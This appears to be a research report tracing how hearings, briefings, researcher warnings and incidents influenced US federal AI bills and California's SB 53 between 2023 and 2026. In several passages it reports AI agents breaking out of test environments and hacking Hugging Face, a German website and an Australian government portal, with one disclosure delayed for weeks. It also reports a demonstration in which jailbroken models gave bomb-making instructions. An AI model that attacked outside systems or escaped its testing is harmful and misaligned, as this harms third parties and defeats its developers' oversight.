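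None of these proposals was based on a new technical finding. In his opening statement, Altman cited more than six months of testing before GPT-4's release as evidence that his company was careful, but he did not use any result from it to argue for licensing. Amodei described the only new research in the July opening statements, a six-month study of whether AI could help people misuse biology. He used it to argue for safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government security experts, but testing was already on Blumenthal's list.

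Amodei also asked for money to improve the science of measuring AI systems, which he said was in its infancy. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal urged governments to stop companies from publishing more large trained models that anyone could adapt. Neither request became one of the framework's five pillars, which were licensing, liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Research funding was the request closest to Amodei's technical expertise, and it would have strengthened the evidence for later decisions.

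By September influence had partly reversed direction, because the witnesses were commenting on an existing text. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the text "a very strong and positive step" and endorsed licences for advanced models. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by mentioning his conversations with industry leaders "like Mr. Smith", so some of the exchange had happened in private.

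Later in that hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff said that legislation had to define "in words" which products it covered, and he asked where the line should fall. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, called it a tough question and said the answer depended on the use. He said a model that chooses a medical procedure needs more oversight than one that controls a building's temperature. Smith drew an analogy with aviation, in which the government certifies an aircraft before an airline can fly it. Both answers described an approach to regulation, but neither gave Ossoff a definition he could put in a bill.

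The framework would have required companies that develop sophisticated models, or models for high-risk situations, to register with the oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). This wording covers both Altman's approach and Montgomery's but does not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk". Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed, not enacted, in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

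### Nine closed forums

While Blumenthal and Hawley were taking public testimony, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited experts and executives to nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums. In May 2024 the group published its conclusions as a "roadmap" of things for Senate committees to fund, study or turn into legislation.

The choice of topics had already limited what the senators would hear. The sessions covered innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, among other subjects. According to *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a point-by-point commentary by a writer worried about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival came up in at most part of the last two forums. The roadmap proposed funding for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)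 and for the new US AI Safety Institute there, but no binding safety duties for developers of frontier models.

The roadmap's most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. The commentary traces this figure to the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body whose 2021 report recommended $8 billion, $16 billion and then $32 billion over three successive years. If that is right, the number came from an older report rather than from the forums. The roadmap also endorsed several bills that senators had already introduced.

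The one notable overlap between the roadmap and public testimony is on funding. In July 2023 Amodei had asked Congress to fund NIST and the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers access to computing power and data, and the roadmap recommended funding for both. Nothing else connects his testimony to the roadmap, and many universities and companies wanted the same funding, so his influence has not been shown. Private sessions may have persuaded senators of many things, but without a public transcript nobody can match a speaker to a line of the roadmap.

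### From licences to a moratorium

In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. This time he said that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous". Asked whether NIST should set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith, who had endorsed licences in September 2023, also testified and expressed similar views.

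Altman told one senator that he still thought some policy was good, but said he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. That may be sincere, and it may also reflect his company's interests or a change of administration. He did not cite a test result as a reason. The senators' questions had also changed. Altman agreed in 2023 when Graham invited him to say that AI needed licences, and in 2025 when Cruz invited him to say that strict rules would lose the race with China.

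The closest match between a witness's proposal and a clause in a bill came from hearings in spring 2025. On 8 April, an analyst from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a House science subcommittee an eight-point agenda that included a national framework to override state and local AI rules or place a moratorium on them. By 21 May, when he testified to a different House subcommittee, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of its budget bill.

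The order of events and the idea are both consistent with his testimony having had an influence, but that influence has not been shown. His agenda offered two options and gave no number of years, and many companies were complaining about state laws at the time. The committee that heard him in April was not the one that took up the issue in May, and he did not claim credit in his own account. His case also rested on competition with China and the burden of complying with many different laws, so even a proven link would be little evidence that technical findings change bills.

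By March 2026 catastrophic risk had dropped off the agenda of at least one subcommittee. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes a 3 March hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help", which Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired. Three of the four witnesses worked for companies in medical AI, robotics and industrial software. The fourth, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling AI research funding. The day before, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had sent the committee written comments calling for formal safety standards.

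The hearing probably did not shape the one bill that Legis1 connects with it, Budd's proposal for a network of automated AI laboratories, because that bill had already cleared committee in February. Budd asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help them, which suggests he was collecting support for another bill. If one appears, their answers will be on record, but his question already contained the idea for it.

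### Inform, publicise or hold to account

Hearings do inform legislators. Hawley said in September 2023 that he had learned a lot from the first two, and Blumenthal's list did get longer. Blumenthal was also open about using hearings for publicity. He told the September audience that the way to build a coalition was to spread the information his colleagues needed "as widely as possible". He had opened the May hearing with a recording of his own voice reading a statement, then revealed that software had cloned the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. In July he recalled that it had frightened many people. Any listener could understand the demonstration, and it got attention that a written report on voice cloning would not have. Publicity looks like the main function of AI hearings in Congress so far, because the ideas in the two credited documents were mostly in circulation before the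 witnesses spoke.

The third purpose is to hold companies to account. In July 2023, Hawley questioned Amodei under oath and established that Google owned a stake in Anthropic of roughly 10% or more. Such facts can matter later, but they don't provide wording for a bill.

Outside the United States, committees combine these purposes differently. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its recommendations show what the committee took from the evidence, and the government's reply, which usually follows, shows whether ministers accepted them. A US hearing can end with only a transcript. Without a bill clause to compare with the evidence, however, an observer cannot assess the evidence's influence on legislation.

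An Australian hearing in October 2026 examined a breach of a government portal by an OpenAI agent. Legislators examining an incident can ask what the agent did, who knew and who should have stopped it, without having to decide whether a forecast is plausible. Two months later, it is too soon to look for the hearing's effect on a statute. If the hearing changes anything, the first sign will probably be in how Australian agencies protect their systems from outside AI agents, because they can often change those protections without new legislation.

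## What did private briefings and public warnings by researchers change?

The effects of private briefings and public warnings are hard to trace, because a briefing usually leaves only an invitation and a few remarks to reporters, and a warning reaches everyone at once. Members of Congress received many of both in 2026, along with news that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. By early December, four bills or drafts on frontier models were under consideration, and none had become law. Their dates and wording give some idea of whether a warning, an incident or an election prompted them.

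### Two sessions in April

Advocacy groups that brief lawmakers sometimes publish how many they have reached. These counts are self-reported, and even an accurate one measures only access.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026 with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. Many members were worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic had recently announced and offered only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would "kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Members also asked about pornographic deepfakes, federal workers'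 use of chatbots and the war with Iran. The article mentions no agreed proposal.

Later that month the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed demonstration, summarised in AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026). Researchers let members try AI models without telling them which ones they were using. Some models refused harmful requests, but others, whose refusals had been disabled, gave instructions for building bombs and planning attacks. The summary doesn't mention any check on whether the answers were accurate or contained anything new to a novice.

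House Republican leaders already aimed to pass a federal AI framework by the end of the year, so the demonstration did not put the subject on the agenda. In July the same committee received the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. That requirement would do little about the danger members had seen, an altered model running on an attacker's own computer. No one has shown that the demonstration influenced the bill.

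The Mythos announcement, in which a company made claims about its own model, had a clearer effect. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, eventually joined him and wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

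### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, to gather comments before anyone introduces it as a bill. It would require frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report dangerous incidents and submit to audits by private organisations licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, California's frontier-model law, so Mythos may explain why Trahan backed the draft but not how those provisions were worded.

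The most contested provision would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. NetChoice, a tech industry group, objected instead to the audits, warning in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that they could expose trade secrets. Bullock objected mainly to the breadth of the override, which he thought made the draft do more harm than good. He also thought the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

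The sponsors split up the draft because it was 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary published at the time, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

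The July bill differs from the June draft in two notable ways. First, its override covers only new state duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Policy Gradients treats this as an answer to the criticism of the draft. That dispute was over which level of government should regulate, and no test result could have settled it. Second, the commerce secretary gained the power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Bullock's list of the draft's main safety provisions includes no such power. The new power partly fills the gap he had identified, but many others had commented on the draft by then, so his influence is unshown.

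### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, two days before the FRONTIER Act appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. The disclosure cannot have prompted the act, because most of the act's content was already in the June draft. The file name of the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also includes the date 21 July, which suggests that the text was nearly finished by the time of the disclosure.

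The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like a response. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers the systems to others, they must also have earned the company at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown.

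But the bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Drafters working from the incident would presumably have covered it, so the sponsors more likely had a text largely ready and took the opportunity to introduce it.

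The Stop Rogue AI Act fits the incident better. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 9 September and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without any human noticing. The bill would have NIST write guidelines for finding AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Because the sponsors cited the incident and the bill's contents match it, its influence on the bill is documented, though they had only announced the bill.

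The incident alone did not move Congress to act. On 29 July Cruz postponed a vote on AI bills in his Senate Commerce Committee because senators could not agree on a package. On 4 September Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described lawmakers as preoccupied with other matters, with the Senate in recess until the 14th. The same day, Reuters revealed another break-in, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

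### September: a resignation and a burst of proposals

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning was an insider's account of what people in the laboratories believe rather than a technical finding, and news reports of it differed. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. WLRN reports him as saying that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The first is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, with a deadline around 2030, while the second is his own prediction, with a deadline around 2036. Coxon may have used both phrasings, but a legislator who read only the first report would have come away with a different claim from one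 who read only the second.

Members of Congress reacted immediately. On 9 September Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, for a special session of Congress. Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Researchers had been testifying to Congress for years, but one policy adviser said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". Coxon got more attention, perhaps because he had just quit his job and millions of people could read what he wrote.

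The most consequential claim about his effect is that the resignation largely motivated a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse (2026) makes this claim in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, citing Semafor's sources. Gold's Semafor article claims only that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. LaCasse's version cannot be right, because Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, written around the end of July, already describes Thune and Klobuchar working on a catastrophic-risk bill.

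The bill also addressed a different risk from the one that concerned Coxon. He was worried about systems that improve themselves beyond human control, while Cruz described legislation on "biological or nuclear threats". The resignation may have made the talks more urgent, but nothing suggests that it changed what the senators were negotiating.

Companies had more direct access. AI laboratories and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft, which the public could not see. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal still appeared far off by 9 October.

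On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Two days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, chips and cyberattacks.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a closed bipartisan briefing for the same week. The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra could have told members directly what investigators had found, but no public record connects the briefing to a clause in a bill. Sanders had already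 announced his own proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, on 3 September, so the briefing cannot have prompted it.

In a letter to House leaders dated 15 September, ten members of Congress from both parties, led by Don Beyer of Virginia, used a specific detail of the break-in to argue for mandatory reporting. They noted that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Several of the signatories had backed mandatory reporting before the break-in. After the letter, the House left for its election recess a day early.

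### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" on 14 September, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Amodei, Altman and Musk. The accord was voluntary and relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, AP reported.

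The executives who gave the warnings took part in the talks, and their warnings probably affected the timing of the accord, but their influence on its terms has not been shown. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, while the measures AP describes concern auditing. The administration had also chosen voluntary checks months earlier, with an executive order in June and a security review for new models in August.

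In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This was the most concrete step the executive branch took after the September warnings. The accord is voluntary, so missing the deadline would break a company's commitment but might not be illegal.

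### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined two issues, so a voter angry about electricity prices would have counted the same as one afraid of losing control of AI.

On 19 November, a bipartisan group launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. The announcement said that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure of similar break-ins by its own models had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). This documents that the incidents influenced the decision to form the caucus, which has no power to write law. Two of its three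 chairs, Beyer and Moran, had been pushing for AI legislation since the summer.

On the same day, Trahan published a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Obernolte, who had insisted on overriding them, has not formally signed on to the new version. The election most likely explains the change, because Trahan's party would soon control the House and no longer needed to offer an override to win Republican support.

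Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) also released an outline of the SAFE AI Act that day. A full discussion draft followed, as did Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with Trahan's revision. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

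| Bill | Sponsors | Who checks the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
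| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies maintain their own means of shutdown | Order a slowdown or shutdown |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three they compare, and its contents also best match the summer's incidents. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the Hugging Face break-in involved a model still inside OpenAI. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, which is what happened to Hugging Face. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs gives as a reason for the bill that companies' models "break out of test environments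 and hack other companies' systems". This documents the incident's influence on the decision to legislate, but its influence on the two clauses is only probable, because she does not connect it to either.

The public warnings most plausibly influenced a third clause, which would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The clause addresses the danger that Coxon and Amodei had described. In the release, Beyer cited "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as a reason for urgency and said he was still seeking their advice on the text.

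However, the clause could equally well have come from several sources. California's governor had recently proposed capping the computing power that companies devote to AI-run research. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei's detailed outline for legislation came out on 30 November and included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. The SAFE AI draft appeared that same week, so the outline probably came too late to shape it. The autumn's argument about self-improving AI very likely influenced the clause, but the evidence doesn't show that any one person's warning probably did.

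One also cannot tell from a company's warnings what law it wants. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's outline six weeks later went further, with independent testing and a government power to block unsafe models.

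### Resistance

Trump's objection was partly about motive. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Cruz was negotiating a safety bill and called the warnings "scary stuff" on television, but he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Neither objection was about what the agents had done to Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had disclosed.

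The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, argued that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China. He wanted Congress to sit down with AI executives instead. His position mattered more than any disagreement over evidence, because the House majority decides which bills reach the floor. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. In late November, Tam noted in *United States* that the federal proposals had not yet become law.

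Johnson loses the speakership in January, but the president can still veto legislation. Wiblin, who wants strict rules soon, wrote in early December in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the votes to override a veto "aren't quite there yet". Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

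## How much of California's frontier AI law came from its expert working group?

California has the best-documented case of expert advice entering an AI law. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), it was likely to be the broadest US public transparency law for AI developers when it took effect in January 2026. Legislative staff credit a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice, and parts of the bill repeat the group's sentences almost word for word. But most of the law's duties were already in a bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier, and companies had adopted many of them voluntarily. A week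 before the final votes, the legislature also dropped the independent audit requirement, the clause closest to the group's advice on checking companies' claims.

### The veto and the request for evidence

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, report incidents and undergo annual outside audits, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bustamante reports in a European legal newsletter that in August, on the industry's advice, Wiener cut a proposed state division for frontier models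 and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of how fast these systems are improving and where they are heading.

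Wiener replied that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and his office rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical support. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found Newsom's message hard to reconcile with the veto. In his reading, the bill would mainly have made companies write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, and Newsom had just said that companies must adopt safety protocols.

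When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers on a "science-based trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. She led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

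### What the experts wrote

The group released a draft on 18 March 2025. Its reviewers ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype. The final version, released on 17 June, incorporated public comments on the draft, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and declined to argue for or against any bill. They mostly synthesised existing work, so the report fell some way short of the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. They explained that the science of testing AI models was too immature for policy to wait for controlled trials, as it might in medicine, and they also counted simulations and historical cases as evidence.

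Two of those cases were about tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and energy companies, which kept internal projections of the harm their products might do. The group concluded from both that AI developers, who know the most about their own models, should disclose what they know, and that outsiders should be able to check it. It called this "trust but verify".

The most recent technical findings came from AI companies. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold and that a later version might be able to significantly help with major cyberattacks. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June, the group wrote that the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

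### From the report into the bill

SB 53 was already before the legislature when the final report appeared. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, and that Assembly amendments later added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Until then the bill mainly concerned whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, both of which Wiener had included in SB 1047. The new duties were in the text by 8 July, three weeks after the final report.

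That timing fits the final report better than the draft, which had been public for ten weeks when the Senate voted. Wiener's vetoed bill had already contained similar duties, so he may have been waiting to see what the governor's own experts would endorse.

The wording is stronger evidence. The findings that opened the July text credited the group by name with "sound principles" and repeated five of its eight principles, some word for word and others shortened. The group had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The bill repeated that sentence with one important omission, third-party evaluations.

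*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, said that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report" but had yet to address a "key element", independent auditing. Wiener agreed to add annual audits. They would have started in 2030, because people commenting on the draft report had pointed out that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed auditing standards.

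Another July amendment is one of the few cases where a finding about frontier models can be traced all the way from a company's tests to a clause. Google and OpenAI had published their results, the group quoted them, and the committee's staff quoted the group. The staff noted that both companies had described their results in terms of thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, while the bill asked only about testing procedures. Wiener agreed to require developers to publish their thresholds and explain how they assess whether a model has reached them, and the law includes that requirement. The staff were responding more to how the companies reported danger than to how much danger they had found.

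A third amendment had a weaker basis in the group's report. It limited the bill to developers with annual revenues above $100 million. Staff presented this as a response to the group's doubts about using computing power to decide which models to regulate. The group had indeed written that a compute threshold, if used at all, would work best as a first filter. But it had also cautioned against general tests of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had mentioned it in a transparency proposal on 7 July.

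The staff's statements, the bill's findings and the matching sentences document the report's influence on the bill. Its sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, also wanted legislators to see this influence. In a letter reprinted in the Senate analysis, Secure AI Project and its allies called the report "the foundation for SB 53" and matched four of its recommendations to parts of the bill. Sponsors have a motive to say their bill came from the governor's experts, but anyone can check the four matches, and they are accurate.

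### What the law kept

The version that Newsom signed dates from 5 September. The table compares it with the group's advice.

| Subject | The group's advice, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Developers should disclose risks, safeguards and how the two relate | Developers with revenues above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Adopted |
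| Incident reporting | Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Adopted, then narrowed to fewer kinds of incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering more than violations of existing law | Covers safety staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act; excludes contractors | Narrowed |
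| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators, if at all | Dropped as a duty |
| Thresholds | Use compute as a first filter at most, be wary of company size, and keep the measures adaptable | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties; a state department recommends updates each year | Narrowed, and partly against the advice |

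The working group worried that employees would have no protection if they reported actions that broke their company's safety policy but were legal. SB 53's whistleblower clause is broader than it looks, and covers safety staff who report that a large developer failed to follow its published framework, because that failure breaks the act. The clause does not cover outside testers, although they may be the first to see a problem.

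Amendments weakened incident reporting more. Under the July text, any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was a critical safety incident, as was any loss of control that damaged property. Under the September text, either counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so the break-in would not meet the law's definition of loss of control, though it might still count as an incident if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The working group had pointed to other industries where governments collect reports of near misses and equipment failures, and most near misses injure nobody.

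### The September amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the cuts and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The staff also gave the experts less credit for the bill than before. In July they wrote that it incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the group, but in September they wrote "some" instead of "major".

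The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, opposed it outright. Parts of the July letter from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies closely resemble the September changes.

- They objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers. The new text gives the Department of Technology power only to recommend changes to the legislature.
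- They objected to counting contractors as employees in the whistleblower clause, and suggested a separate term that would protect both groups. The new text goes further and leaves contractors out.
- They asked for an intent standard in the ban on misleading statements. The new text exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.
- They asked that existing documents such as model cards, which companies already publish with new models, should satisfy the reporting duty. The new text allows this.

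Given these matches, the trade groups probably influenced the September text, and the staff's general remark about opposition concerns also supports this. The three best-known cuts are harder to attribute.

No one is on record asking for the audit clause to be removed. Audits don't appear in the objections the committee printed, and the July letter concerned a version of the bill without them. The closest thing to a recorded objection is a complaint about the shortage of auditors, which the working group relayed from its own commenters and which the 2030 start date was meant to address. In September, staff noted that the clause had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but they gave no separate reason for its removal.

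The trade groups had not requested the rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million either. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and they quoted the working group's warning about company-size tests. The higher threshold meant that developers with revenues between the two figures no longer had to publish a safety framework. But the September text also requires anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, whereas the July amendments would have exempted every developer below $100 million from the whole law. This partly addresses the working group's concern about small firms with powerful models.

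The September text cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and replaced the earlier tiers with a single ceiling, under which the amount depends on severity. The $10 million maximum had applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, while an unknowing violation that caused no harm had carried at most $10,000 and a 30-day chance to fix it. Trade groups still complained that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error, but for the companies with the heaviest duties, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under SB 1047, a first offence that caused harm could have cost up to 10% of the computing bill for training the model, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

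The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8, a much narrower margin than its unanimous vote in May.

### What would have happened without the report

Most of SB 53 has a source other than the working group. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, already included safety protocols with public versions, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, CalCompute and the same compute threshold. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, so Wiener could have copied from that too.

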